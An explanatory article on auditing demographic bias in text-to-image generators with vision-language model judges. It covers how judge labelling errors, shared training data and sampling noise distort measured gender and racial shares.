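# Auditing demographic bias in generated images with vision-language models that may themselves be biased

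## What an automated audit of generated images does

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. A description such as "a doctor" does not specify the person's gender, age or skin tone, but any picture of a doctor will suggest them. Researchers audit generators for demographic bias by measuring how often different groups appear across hundreds of pictures. Most researchers use a second AI model to label the pictures, then count the labels.

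In a hypothetical audit, an auditor gives an image generator the prompt "a photo of a CEO" 2,000 times. A second model labels 234 of the people pictured as women and 1,766 as men, so the auditor reports that 88% of the generator's CEOs are men. But nobody has checked the second model's accuracy. If it tends to label women with short hair and a suit jacket as men, the audit undercounts the women in the images. If it tends to label men as women, the generator's share of men is even higher than reported. What can we learn about a generator's demographic bias from a labelling model that has its own?

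The generator is the model under audit, and the judge is the model that labels the generator's pictures. The judge is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in both images and text. A group's share is the proportion of pictures that show that group.

Published audits resemble the invented one more than they should. For prompts that describe a single person, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a 79% share of men for the image generator built into GPT-4o and 86% for the older DALL·E 3. It gives no accuracy figure for whatever assigned the labels. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used software to label 8,100 images, and one of the two authors looked at 50 of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers content policy violations but gives no demographic shares, so anyone who wants them has to look to outside audits.

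### From prompt to share

An audit starts with prompts that don't specify the demographic attribute being audited. Most researchers fill in a template, which *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes as usually "a photo of" followed by a profession, an adjective or an activity. Others take captions from image datasets or have a language model write the prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) used a language model instructed to avoid gendered words. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used places and surnames as well as occupations ("A person from Baltimore"), and always asked for something close to an ID photo, with one person facing the camera against a clean background. This makes labelling more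 reliable, but the results describe a generator's ID photos, which may differ from the pictures that ordinary users request.

Two neutral prompts for the same job can produce different proportions of men. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the generator Midjourney produced men in 82.1% of images when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role, with 67 images for each type of prompt. Gupta and Brown tried five phrasings per occupation on four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available generators. The percentage of men varied between phrasings, with an average standard deviation of 9.6 points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest. Some of that variation is probably noise, because each percentage is based on 20 images. For an occupation shown as three-quarters male, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 10 points.

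The next step is to generate many images per prompt. Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt yields a different image each time, and a single image can't establish a tendency. OpenAI sampled each prompt 20 times, and Mucher and colleagues sampled each 100 times. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) used 500 images for every pairing of four prompts with 62 occupations. When a group's share is near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 images and about 2 with 2,000. More images reduce this sampling error but not systematic errors in the judge's labels.

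Some requests produce no image. Contreras sent 75 prompts to each of 13 commercial generators and received 965 images instead of 975, because two Amazon generators refused ten requests between them. Most of the refused requests were for authority figures, where one might expect a strong skew.

The auditor then has to find the person in each image. Seshadri and colleagues first ran a face detector and kept only images with exactly one face. They also dropped any image whose label had a probability below 0.9 according to the judge. *BiasIG* (2026), an audit tool, repeats the question when the judge returns "unknown" and discards the image if the judge still can't label it. Such filters help prevent wrong labels, but the demographic shares then describe only the images that passed.

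What remains is counting. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, write the share of attribute *a* under prompt *p*, over N images, in a form equivalent to this:

share(a | p) = (1/N) × (number of images i for which f(G(p)ᵢ) = a)

The formula contains two models, the generator G and the judge f, but an audit reports the result as a property of G. In the invented example, the share of women is 234/2,000, or 11.7%, and that number depends on f as much as on G.

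Many audits then condense the shares into a single score. For race, Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the generator's shares and the reference shares. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. OpenAI instead measures how often a set of 20 images from one prompt includes more than one gender or race. This measure is sensitive to labelling errors, since a single mislabelled image can make a uniform set count as mixed.

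### How a judge arrives at a label

The oldest widely used judge is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and converts a caption into another list of the same length. Its training made the lists for matching images and captions point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how well two lists u and v agree in direction:

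cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

To label gender, the auditor writes a caption for each label, typically "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and gives the image the label whose caption CLIP places closer to it. The method is called "zero-shot" because it uses CLIP without training it for this task.

The label depends on small differences in similarity scores. Suppose an image scores 0.26 against the caption for a man and 0.24 against the one for a woman. CLIP normally multiplies similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so the probability of "man" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Without a cut-off, the image counts as a man. The 0.9 cut-off that Seshadri and colleagues used would exclude it, but a gap of 0.022 instead of 0.020 would have kept it in. CLIP can return "neither" only if the auditor supplies a caption for it. It also compares captions with the whole picture,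 so clothing and background can affect the result along with the face.

An auditor using a question-answering VLM shows it the image, asks a question such as "What is the gender of the person?", and sorts the written reply into a category. Early audits used BLIP and BLIP-2; audits now use general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. Mucher and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the person's apparent race or ethnicity from five options and reply with nothing else. Contreras used a language-model judge that gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the person was a man, with a confidence score and a short explanation. *BiasIG* fine-tunes a small VLM on labelled faces and asks it for sex, race and age in turn.

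Captioning is an indirect version of the same approach. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, had BLIP describe each picture and then counted words. For one version of Stable Diffusion, "man" appeared 1,326 times and "woman" 940 times under gender-neutral prompts. Jaiswal and colleagues have ChatGPT-5 write the captions, then search them for terms that indicate gender, ethnicity and skin tone, so the result also depends on the word list. The search checks for female terms first, so a caption that mentions a woman and a man would presumably count as female. A person whose gender the caption leaves out counts as unknown, even if it is obvious in the picture.

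Dedicated face classifiers are narrower. They find the face, crop it, and pass it through a network that has one output for each of a fixed set of categories. The category with the highest output becomes the label. FairFace is a collection of face photographs, balanced by race, with a classifier trained on it. DeepFace is free software for several kinds of face analysis. Both were trained mainly on photographs of real people, and Gupta and Brown note that DeepFace may therefore make errors on generated faces.

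Two surveys from 2024 show roughly how common each kind was. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers. Eight used zero-shot CLIP, five used BLIP or BLIP-2 for gender, three used FairFace, one used DeepFace, and seven relied on human labels for demographic attributes, with some papers counted in more than one category. The other survey, by Wu and colleagues, includes a table with 16 entries that label gender, two of which used human labellers. One survey classifies BLIP-2 under question answering, while the other groups it with CLIP as a method that compares embeddings.

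Large VLMs have since become more common as judges, but older models are still used. *GLEaN* (2026), a workshop paper, labels gender with zero-shot CLIP. The judge and the generator can also share a developer or even a component. Mucher and colleagues used Google's Gemini to label images from Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

The amount of checking varies a good deal, and it has not grown in step with the number of images.

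| Audit | Judge | Images | Images that people also labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | not named | 20 per prompt | none reported |
| Contreras | language-model judge | 965 | 140, by one person |
| Gupta and Brown | DeepFace | 8,100 | 50, by one author |
| Mucher and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45,000 | 300, by two team members |

### Compared with what?

A share can be judged biased only by comparing it with a reference. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main targets for representation. Demographic parity means equal shares, such as half women and half men. Proportional representation means matching real-world shares, usually taken from census or workforce statistics. In the invented case, the same 11.7% share of women is 38 percentage points below parity but 19 points below the 31% that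 Gupta and Brown give for women among US chief executives.

The choice of reference matters less where the references nearly coincide. For professions without a strong gender stereotype, Contreras found that men make up 49.8% of the US workforce on average but 68.3% of the generated images, so men are overrepresented compared with either the workforce or an even split.

Using workforce statistics also requires decisions, even though they look like the more factual choice. Women make up 48% of US scientists, but their share ranges from about 20% in physics to about 75% in psychology, and a prompt for "a scientist" does not specify a field or a country. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) groups occupations by Finnish statistics and notes that some would belong to a different group in other countries. Mucher and colleagues compared three generators with the US census and found that Stable Diffusion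 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from it. They add that its output, with many more Asian faces, looks more like the world's population.

A perfect match also does not establish what a generator should show. Mucher and colleagues point out that 5% of US lawyers are Black and ask whether pictures of lawyers should repeat that figure or show a more equal future. They leave the answer to the institutions that use the audit. OpenAI likewise says that its figures do not imply a single correct balance. However, Smith and colleagues found that researchers mostly adopt a target without defending it. The software-engineering site Modeling Languages describes ImageBiTe, an audit tool that uses a VLM as judge and requires users to set the target themselves by entering the expected share of each group and a tolerance before it runs.

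Choosing whether to compare the images against parity or workforce statistics is a value judgement, separate from measurement error. An auditor can have good reasons for choosing parity and still use a judge that miscounts women, and even a perfectly accurate judge would not settle which comparison is right.

### Perceived gender, perceived race

A generated person has no identity to ask about, unlike a real person in a photograph, who could at least in principle say how they identify. Contreras therefore uses the term "gender presentation" for the visual cues that people interpret as male or female, and Wan and colleagues interpret gender in that sense throughout the literature on generated images. Perceived gender and perceived race are the categories that a viewer assigns from appearance. Saying that an image truly shows a woman can only mean that people who look at it see a woman.

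Apparent race is a reasonable target for an audit of representation, since viewers respond to what they see. But the US census records the race that people report for themselves or their household, so an audit that compares generated faces with census figures is comparing appearance with self-description. The mismatch is greatest for Hispanic people. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that this category is based on linguistic origin and can go with any appearance. Their judge and their human raters also agreed least on it.

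The categories also leave people out. DeepFace has two outputs for gender, and only six of the 36 papers surveyed by Wan and colleagues went beyond a binary. Adding a third category does not easily solve this, because a non-binary identity has no fixed look. Seshadri and colleagues kept to two categories partly because guessing from appearance could misrepresent the people a third category is meant to include. Wan and colleagues describe another approach, which detects items such as trousers and compares how often they appear, without assigning anyone a gender.

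Racial categories differ between audits. Mucher and colleagues use five, including "Other", while DeepFace uses six and OpenAI seven. Jaiswal and colleagues have a separate category for faces that most viewers would call South Asian. DeepFace labels these faces Indian, and Mucher and colleagues have to count them as Asian or Other. Shares from different audits are therefore hard to compare even when every judge is accurate. The choice of categories can also depend on which faces the judge classifies reliably. Mucher and colleagues put Native and Pacific Islander people under "Other", citing evidence that classifiers without special training are most reliable for Black, Asian and White faces, so their audit can't report a separate share for either group.

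## How labelling errors change the measured share

In the invented audit, the judge labelled 234 of 2,000 CEOs as women. Suppose people looking at the same images would see 200 women and 1,800 men, so the true share of women is 10%. The judge's sensitivity, the probability that it labels a woman as a woman, is 0.90 here. Its specificity, the probability that it does not label a man as a woman, is 0.97. These values are realistic. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, had two people label 6,000 generated images. Where the people could tell the gender, CLIP labelled 90% of the women and 97% of the men correctly.

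| | Labelled as women | Labelled as men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly women | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Truly men | 54 | 1,746 | 1,800 |
| Total | 234 | 1,766 | 2,000 |

The judge's error rate is more than three times as high for women as for men. But men outnumber women nine to one, so most of the wrong labels are men labelled as women. The auditor reports that women make up 11.7% of the images instead of the true 10%, and 54 of the 234 people counted as women are men.

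The same arithmetic works for any true share. An image with the label "woman" shows either a woman whom the judge recognised or a man whom it mislabelled, and the measured share is the sum of the two:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

In the example, the measured share is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.117. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this formula the classical misclassification relationship in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. It is much older than AI judges, and epidemiologists use it for diagnostic tests. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* gives an example in which 10% of patients have a condition and the test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, so the measured prevalence is 16%.

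Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives a more convenient version:

measured share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share

For the invented judge, the measured share is 3% plus 0.87 times the true share. A generator that never showed a woman would score 3% on average, and one that showed only women would score 90%. A balanced generator would score 46.5%, so an auditor who compared that score with 50% would find a shortfall of 3.5 percentage points that doesn't exist. An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true share.

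False positives distort a group's measured share most when the generator rarely shows that group. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compared CLIP with DeepFace on 140 people cropped from generated images of a respected hospital doctor. DeepFace labelled 13 of them as women. CLIP labelled 12 of those 13 as women, along with about 21 of the 127 people whom DeepFace labelled as men. This made the share of women about 24% by CLIP's labels and 9% by DeepFace's. The paper treats the comparison as evidence that CLIP is largely unbiased, which is hard to accept when CLIP counted about two and a half times as many women as DeepFace. Nobody labelled these images by hand, so some of the error could also be DeepFace's.

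### Where the errors cancel

The invented judge overstates the share of women when it is 10% and understates it when it is 50%. Somewhere in between, the women it misses and the men it adds are equal in number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which this happens:

cancellation point = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

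If the judge mislabels 10% of women as men and 3% of men as women, the errors cancel when the true share of women is 0.03/0.13, or about 23%. For example, if 460 of 2,000 images showed women, the judge would miss 46 of them and label about 46 men as women. The auditor would report the correct share, 23%, despite about 92 wrong labels.

A judge can therefore report an accurate total even if it mislabels many images. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88 has four times the error rates of the first judge, but its errors also cancel when women make up 23% of the images. Anyone who compared only the two judges' totals on a generator with that share would rate them equally good. On the CEO images, the worse judge would report 16.8% women. Lyu and colleagues found that real detectors can also come close to the right bias score while mislabelling many women.

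Overall accuracy is not a much better guide. The invented judge labels 96.3% of the CEO images correctly but only 93.5% of a balanced set, although its error rate for each gender is the same in both. A judge that labelled everyone as a man would label 90% of the CEO images correctly.

### Constant errors shrink a difference

Audits often compare two generators, which cancels some of the error. Suppose one generator shows 30% women and another 50%. The hypothetical judge measures 29.1% and 46.5%, so a true gap of 20 points becomes 17.4. Each measured share is 0.87 times the true share plus 3 points, the judge's false positive rate. Subtracting one share from the other removes the 3 points and leaves 0.87 times the true gap. The factor 0.87 is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index.

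*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) states the general result for AI judges that compare versions of a software agent. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions and Youden's index is positive, the measured gap has the right sign and is never larger than the true one. Constant error rates can make a real difference too small to detect, but they can't create a difference on average. Ratios are less reliable. If one generator shows 1% women and another 10%, the true ratio is ten to one, but the invented judge measures 3.9% and 11.7%, a ratio of three to one.

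When a generator is compared with a fixed reference, such as parity or workforce statistics, the judge's errors don't cancel because its labels weren't used to produce the reference. The whole error stays in the result. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for assessing studies of exposure to risks at work, makes a similar distinction between estimating a prevalence and comparing groups. Even constant misclassification can bias a prevalence. In a comparison, constant misclassification nearly always moves the result towards no difference, while misclassification that differs between the groups can move it in either direction.

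### Context-dependent errors can create one

A judge's error rates are the same for every prompt if they depend only on the gender of the person shown. If the judge also uses the uniform, the tools or the room as clues, its error rates will differ between prompts. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of women and men for both "nurse" and "engineer", but the judge is more likely to label a person as a woman if they are wearing a nurse's uniform. The measured share of women will then be higher for "nurse" than for "engineer", even though the true shares are equal.

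| Prompt | True share of women | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 50% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 54% |
| Engineer | 50% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 40.5% |

The auditor reports a stereotype of 13.5 points, all of which comes from the judge's labelling errors. The judge could still seem reliable, because its accuracy on an even mix of these images would be 92%.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact expression for the distortion. Each prompt has a signed error, equal to the false positives minus the false negatives as a proportion of all images:

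signed error = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share) − (1 − sensitivity) × true share

The measured gap differs from the true gap by the difference between the two signed errors. The signed error is +4 points for nurses and −9.5 for engineers, which accounts for the 13.5-point difference. These errors can also reverse the direction of a real gap. If women made up 45% of the nurses and 50% of the engineers, the judge would measure 49.6% and 40.5%.

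Crayton and Li found such distortions in evaluations of text and software. Crayton studied whether chatbots made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.916 out of 1. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, though with only 48 responses per prompt the spread could be due to chance. Better evidence comes from 300 matched cases, where the scorer's labels showed one prompt raising the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. Labels from a separate language model, used as the reference, showed an increase of 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. In Li's study, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that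 didn't count in the reference score.

The clearest evidence for images concerns people whose gender is not visible. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 images of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations and had a person discard any with visible signs of gender. They then told four VLMs to guess "male" or "female". All four labelled every construction worker male, while they labelled 33% to 58% of nurses male, depending on the model. The two sets differed mainly in occupation, so occupation presumably drove the answers.

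However, the models did not always follow the stereotype. They labelled 88% to 97% of hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. The bias a judge adds may therefore be hard to predict from the occupation alone, but it could still affect the results of an ordinary audit. If one image in ten hid the person's gender and one of these models, Qwen2-VL, had to guess, its answers would raise the measured share of women among nurses by 6.7 percentage points and leave the share among construction workers unchanged.

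### Is the bias too large for the judge to explain?

Some auditors accept that their judge is imperfect but argue that no plausible error could account for their result. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people in Gupta and Brown's images as men, and one author's labels agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 images. By the misclassification formula, if the true share of men were 50%, DeepFace would have to label more than half of all women as men while making no errors on men. A result of 48 out of 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13.5%. Even if every one of those errors labelled a woman as a man, the true share of men would be about 63%, still a majority.

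The argument is much weaker for individual occupations. The four open generators in the study account for 80 combinations of occupation and model, more than the number of images the author checked, so the sample can't show whether DeepFace errs more on, say, engineers than on nurses. Gupta and Brown treat 16 of the 80 results as only indicative because those results lie within the sampling margin of 50%.

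*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to race and argues that FairFace would have to mislabel a large proportion of non-White faces as White to produce the measured excess. The audit also used a classifier for attractiveness, which had an error rate of 23% on female faces and 9% on male ones. The proportion of faces it classified as unattractive rose from 3.4% under neutral prompts to 17.3% under prompts for anger. An error rate that increased with angry expressions could produce that rise, but the difference in error rates between women and men couldn't if the mix of the two stayed the same.

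### Three or more categories

With several racial categories, a single sensitivity and specificity are not enough to describe the judge, because the measured shares also depend on which wrong label an image receives. A confusion matrix records how often each group receives each label. In the invented matrix below, the judge is good at recognising White and Black people but labels 35% of Latino people as White.

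| True category | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Black | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| Latino | 35% | 5% | 60% |

Suppose that a generator's true shares are 60% White, 20% Black and 20% Latino. The measured White share adds up the three ways of receiving that label:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.644

The same calculation gives 19.6% for Black people and 16.0% for Latino people. The judge mislabels two-fifths of the Latino images, but the Latino share falls by only a fifth because it also labels some White and Black people as Latino, which partly offsets the loss.

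Constant errors also do more harm when there are more than two categories. Suppose that 60% of the people shown by each of two generators are White, and that the rest are all Black in one and all Latino in the other. A judge with the same confusion matrix for both measures a White share of 57.8% for the first and 71.0% for the second. The specificity of the label "White" depends on who the other people are, so the measured White shares can differ when the true shares are equal, even if the judge's error rates never change.

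A matrix for three categories contains six independent error rates, and one for seven categories contains 42. When categories are ordered, AI judges also tend to avoid the extremes. Lee and colleagues simulated such a judge rating 1,000 papers on a six-point review scale. It labelled 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and 40 "strong reject" when the true number was 50.

### Sampling error, and scores that can't reach zero

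More images reduce only the sampling error, so they can make a wrong result look more certain. If an audit of the CEO prompt measured 11.7% women in 200 images, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 16% and include the true share of 10%. With 2,000 images and the same measured share, the interval would run from 10.3% to 13.1% and exclude the true share. Lee and colleagues simulated this problem with 1,000 cases per evaluation and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The usual interval almost never contained the true share, except when that share was close to the cancellation point.

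Some bias scores also turn sampling error into apparent bias. Lyu and colleagues use a common score of this type. For each prompt, they divide the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women by the total. They average this over 100 prompts, with 20 images each. A score of 0 means equal numbers of men and women for every prompt, and 1 means each prompt produced only men or only women.

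Even with a perfectly balanced generator and a perfect judge, the expected score is 0.176 when each prompt has 20 images. Each image is equivalent to a coin toss, and 20 tosses produce exactly ten heads only about 18% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 contributes 0.2 to the score, whichever gender is ahead. Averaging over more prompts doesn't lower this expected score, because every uneven split counts as positive. With more images per prompt, it falls to 0.08 at 100 images and 0.02 at 2,000.

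Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that sampling noise inflates, on average, scores that summarise differences between groups. Their proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. They also show that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can give misleading intervals because it starts from the inflated score and adds more sampling noise.

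Absolute differences are still worth using because, as *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) points out, signed differences cancel if a generator makes every nurse a woman and every doctor a man. The paper's own score is the share of the more common gender among ten images per profession. A balanced generator would average about 62% on this score by chance, rather than 50%.

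The inflation is greatest for balanced prompts and almost disappears for lopsided ones, so an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. For a prompt that truly gives 80% men, the expected score at 20 images is almost exactly the correct 0.6. The generators that Lyu and colleagues tested scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on human labels, far above what chance would produce, and subtracting 0.18 from those scores would overcorrect them. Labelling errors can also lower the score. A prompt that produces only men should score 1, but with the invented judge it would score 0.94 on average.

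Distances between whole distributions have the same problem, including the total variation distance that Mucher and colleagues use for race. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the colours of generated objects change when a faster generator replaces a slower one. In simulations with 64 images per prompt and no real difference, the average distance was 0.197, and a test based on it raised a false alarm 98% of the time. They then subtracted the distance expected from chance, which they estimated by repeatedly drawing two samples from the slower generator's images. This cut the average to 0.008, but the false-alarm rate was still 56%.

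Splitting the images in half reduced the false-alarm rate to 5.2%, close to the 5% that such a test should have. The first half shows which categories appear to have gained or lost, and the second measures the change in those directions. Chance differences in the first half are unlikely to recur in the second, so they can lower the measured change as well as raise it.

Small samples also make rankings of individual prompts unreliable. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for stereotypes in generated images, compared bias scores from single seeds, the numbers that set a generator's starting noise. Scores from two seeds had a correlation of only 0.62. Averaging three seeds raised the reliability to 0.83, and the benchmark's guidelines recommend using at least three.

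## When the judge and the generator learned from the same sources

Using one AI model to audit another can be circular in three ways. The simplest is that the judge is itself biased. The audit then measures the judge's bias along with the generator's, as in the invented CEO audit, where a true share of 10% women was measured as 11.7%. If people label a random sample of the audited images, the auditor can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the measured share.

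The judge and the generator may also have training data or a component in common, such as the text encoder that Stable Diffusion takes from CLIP, so that the judge's errors are related to the generator's bias. Human labels can correct the measured share here too, because the correction depends only on how often the judge is wrong about these images, whatever the cause. But the labeled sample has to come from the same generator and prompts, since the judge may make different errors on another generator's images. It also has to include images the judge was unsure of. If the auditor has already discarded those, as some audits do, the sample can't be used to check how the judge handles them.

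The third problem is that nobody has compared the judge with an independent observation. Some auditors check it against another model, or against the prompt, assuming that a request for "a female doctor" produced one. Calibration can't fix such a check, so human labels have to replace it. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates as the first on the 2,000 CEO images, and both label the same 15 women as men and the same 40 men as women. They agree on 98.1% of the images, although each is wrong about 74 of them. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 93%, so their shared mistakes make them look more reliable. An auditor who corrected the first judge to match the second would get 11.7% again, because that is the second judge's result.

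### From a skewed embedding to skewed pictures

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, September 2024) shows most clearly how a single skewed component can affect both the images and their evaluation. Because it uses CLIP and Stable Diffusion 2.1 and dates from 2024, it is better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of the effect in current generators.

Their theorem concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually, guided by an embedding of the prompt. Suppose the embedding of "nurse" is very close to the embedding of "woman nurse". If a small change in the embedding can cause only a proportionately small change in the denoising, the two prompts produce nearly the same mix of pictures. If "woman nurse" and "man nurse" also produce clearly different pictures, few of the pictures for "nurse" can show men.

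The theorem states this using total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If the distance between "nurse" and "woman nurse" is at most ε, the distance between "nurse" and "man nurse" is at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.05, at most about 10% of the pictures for "nurse" could be of the kind that "man nurse" produces.

Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires extremely close embeddings. The permitted distance shrinks as the denoising period lengthens and as the generator becomes more sensitive to its embedding. CLIP doesn't obviously meet this condition. Its embedding of "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse". The theorem therefore describes an extreme case, and only an experiment can show whether an ordinary skew matters.

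One study of 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1 found that professions whose CLIP embeddings leaned towards men tended to have more men in the generated pictures, but the correlation was mild. CLIP also labelled the pictures, so both measurements came from the same model. The generator had also been trained on skewed images, which could have produced the correlation even if the embeddings had no effect.

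To separate the two explanations, they trained a small diffusion model from scratch on balanced data. They used Stable Diffusion to create 36,000 training images, with 6,000 of men and 6,000 of women for each of three words: "nurse", "philosopher" and "person". The word embeddings came from an older language model with known gender biases. "Nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with "woman" and 0.26 with "man", "philosopher" is closer to "man", and "person" is about equally close to both. Because the training images were balanced, any gender skew in the output would have to come from the embeddings.

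The trained model made 170 small pictures for each word. Two people discarded the unusable ones and agreed on a gender for the rest.

| Word | Images labelled | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 130 | 44.6% |

Both skews match the direction of the embeddings, but the samples are small. The result for nurses is at the edge of what a balanced generator could produce by chance, and the result for philosophers is well within that range. The labellers also discarded more than a third of the nurse pictures, some because the gender was unclear, which could have changed the balance. The experiment gives some evidence that embeddings alone can skew a generator, but it suggests a much weaker effect than the near-total dominance in the theorem.

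### The same captions, two models

Much of the skew in both kinds of model probably comes from their training data. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, learned from LAION-400M, a public collection of roughly 400 million captioned images from the web. Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that probably has a similar mix of content.

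Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in that image collection. They labelled 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", they then found the images whose captions contained the word. Among those that showed only men or only women, they calculated the share that showed women.

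These shares predicted the bias of the trained models fairly well. For CLIP, Girrbach and colleagues measured whether a word's embedding was closer to pictures of women or of men. A straight-line fit from the dataset shares explained between 57% and 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures per word and counted the women. The fit explained about 64% of the variation in that count between words. A CLIP judge and a Stable Diffusion generator can therefore share a gender bias about an occupation when they have learned from similar captions. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared alongside people who weren't White.

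The study has some circularity. Three VLMs labelled a sample of people, and the images they agreed on became the training set for the classifier that labelled LAION-400M. One of the three, InternVL3, also labelled the Stable Diffusion images. If InternVL3 tended to label people in hospitals as women, the measured share of women for "nurse" would rise in both the dataset and the generated images, which would strengthen the correlation.

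The classifier's 97.2% accuracy mostly measures its agreement with the three VLMs. On two other datasets of annotated people, it was right 95% and 90% of the time. Two people also labelled 648 images, and the classifier never confused men with women in that sample. It did sometimes assign a gender where the two people considered it unclear, apparently because of clothing. The CLIP result is less exposed to this problem because it compares embeddings and doesn't need a VLM to label generated pictures. The link between data and model bias is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the labels, though its exact strength could be.

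### A shared skew can exaggerate a stereotype

When a judge's task is to count people, sharing the generator's skew can make it overstate the generator's bias rather than miss it. Take the judge from the earlier example that relied on uniforms and tools. If a generator truly shows 70% women among nurses and 30% among engineers, this judge measures 71.6% and 24.7%, because it labels unclear cases using the same stereotype that skewed the images. The measured gap is almost 47 points, while the true gap is 40.

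A shared skew can also hide bias. In the invented CEO audit, the judge makes more errors on women than on men and still understates the imbalance. An auditor needs independent labels for the audited pictures to determine which way the error goes, because knowing that the two models learned from the same data isn't enough.

### Scores that reward the stereotype

Evaluators also use CLIP to score how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIPScore, a widely used measure, is based on the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the prompt's. If CLIP and the generator share a skew, this score makes a stereotyped generator look better.

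To test CLIPScore, Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images. They scored the whole set against the prompt "doctor" and then against "nurse". Photographs of men scored higher on one prompt and photographs of women on the other. Differences in photo quality couldn't explain this, because both prompts were tested on the same photographs.

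| Prompt | Average score, men | Average score, women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 | +0.020 |
| Nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

A generator that made only male doctors and female nurses would average 0.817 across the two prompts, and a balanced generator 0.796. Kuchlous and colleagues put the stereotyped generator's advantage over a balanced one at more than 5%, but by their own averages, it is about 2.5%. The advantage is about 5% only over a generator that made only female doctors and male nurses. They don't report a margin of error or how many photographs they used, but even a 2.5% advantage could matter to a developer choosing between two similar generators.

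They also require a fair score's average for each group to be within some margin α of the true average. If men and women truly match the prompt equally well, two generators' scores can differ by at most 2α, whatever mix of men and women they produce. Checking this requires people to rate at least a fixed set of pictures to get true scores.

The proposed fix compares each picture with "male doctor" and "female doctor" instead of "doctor", and keeps the higher score. In testing, this score stayed roughly constant as the proportion of men changed. An alternative, which averages the picture embeddings before comparing them with the prompt, did no better than the original score.

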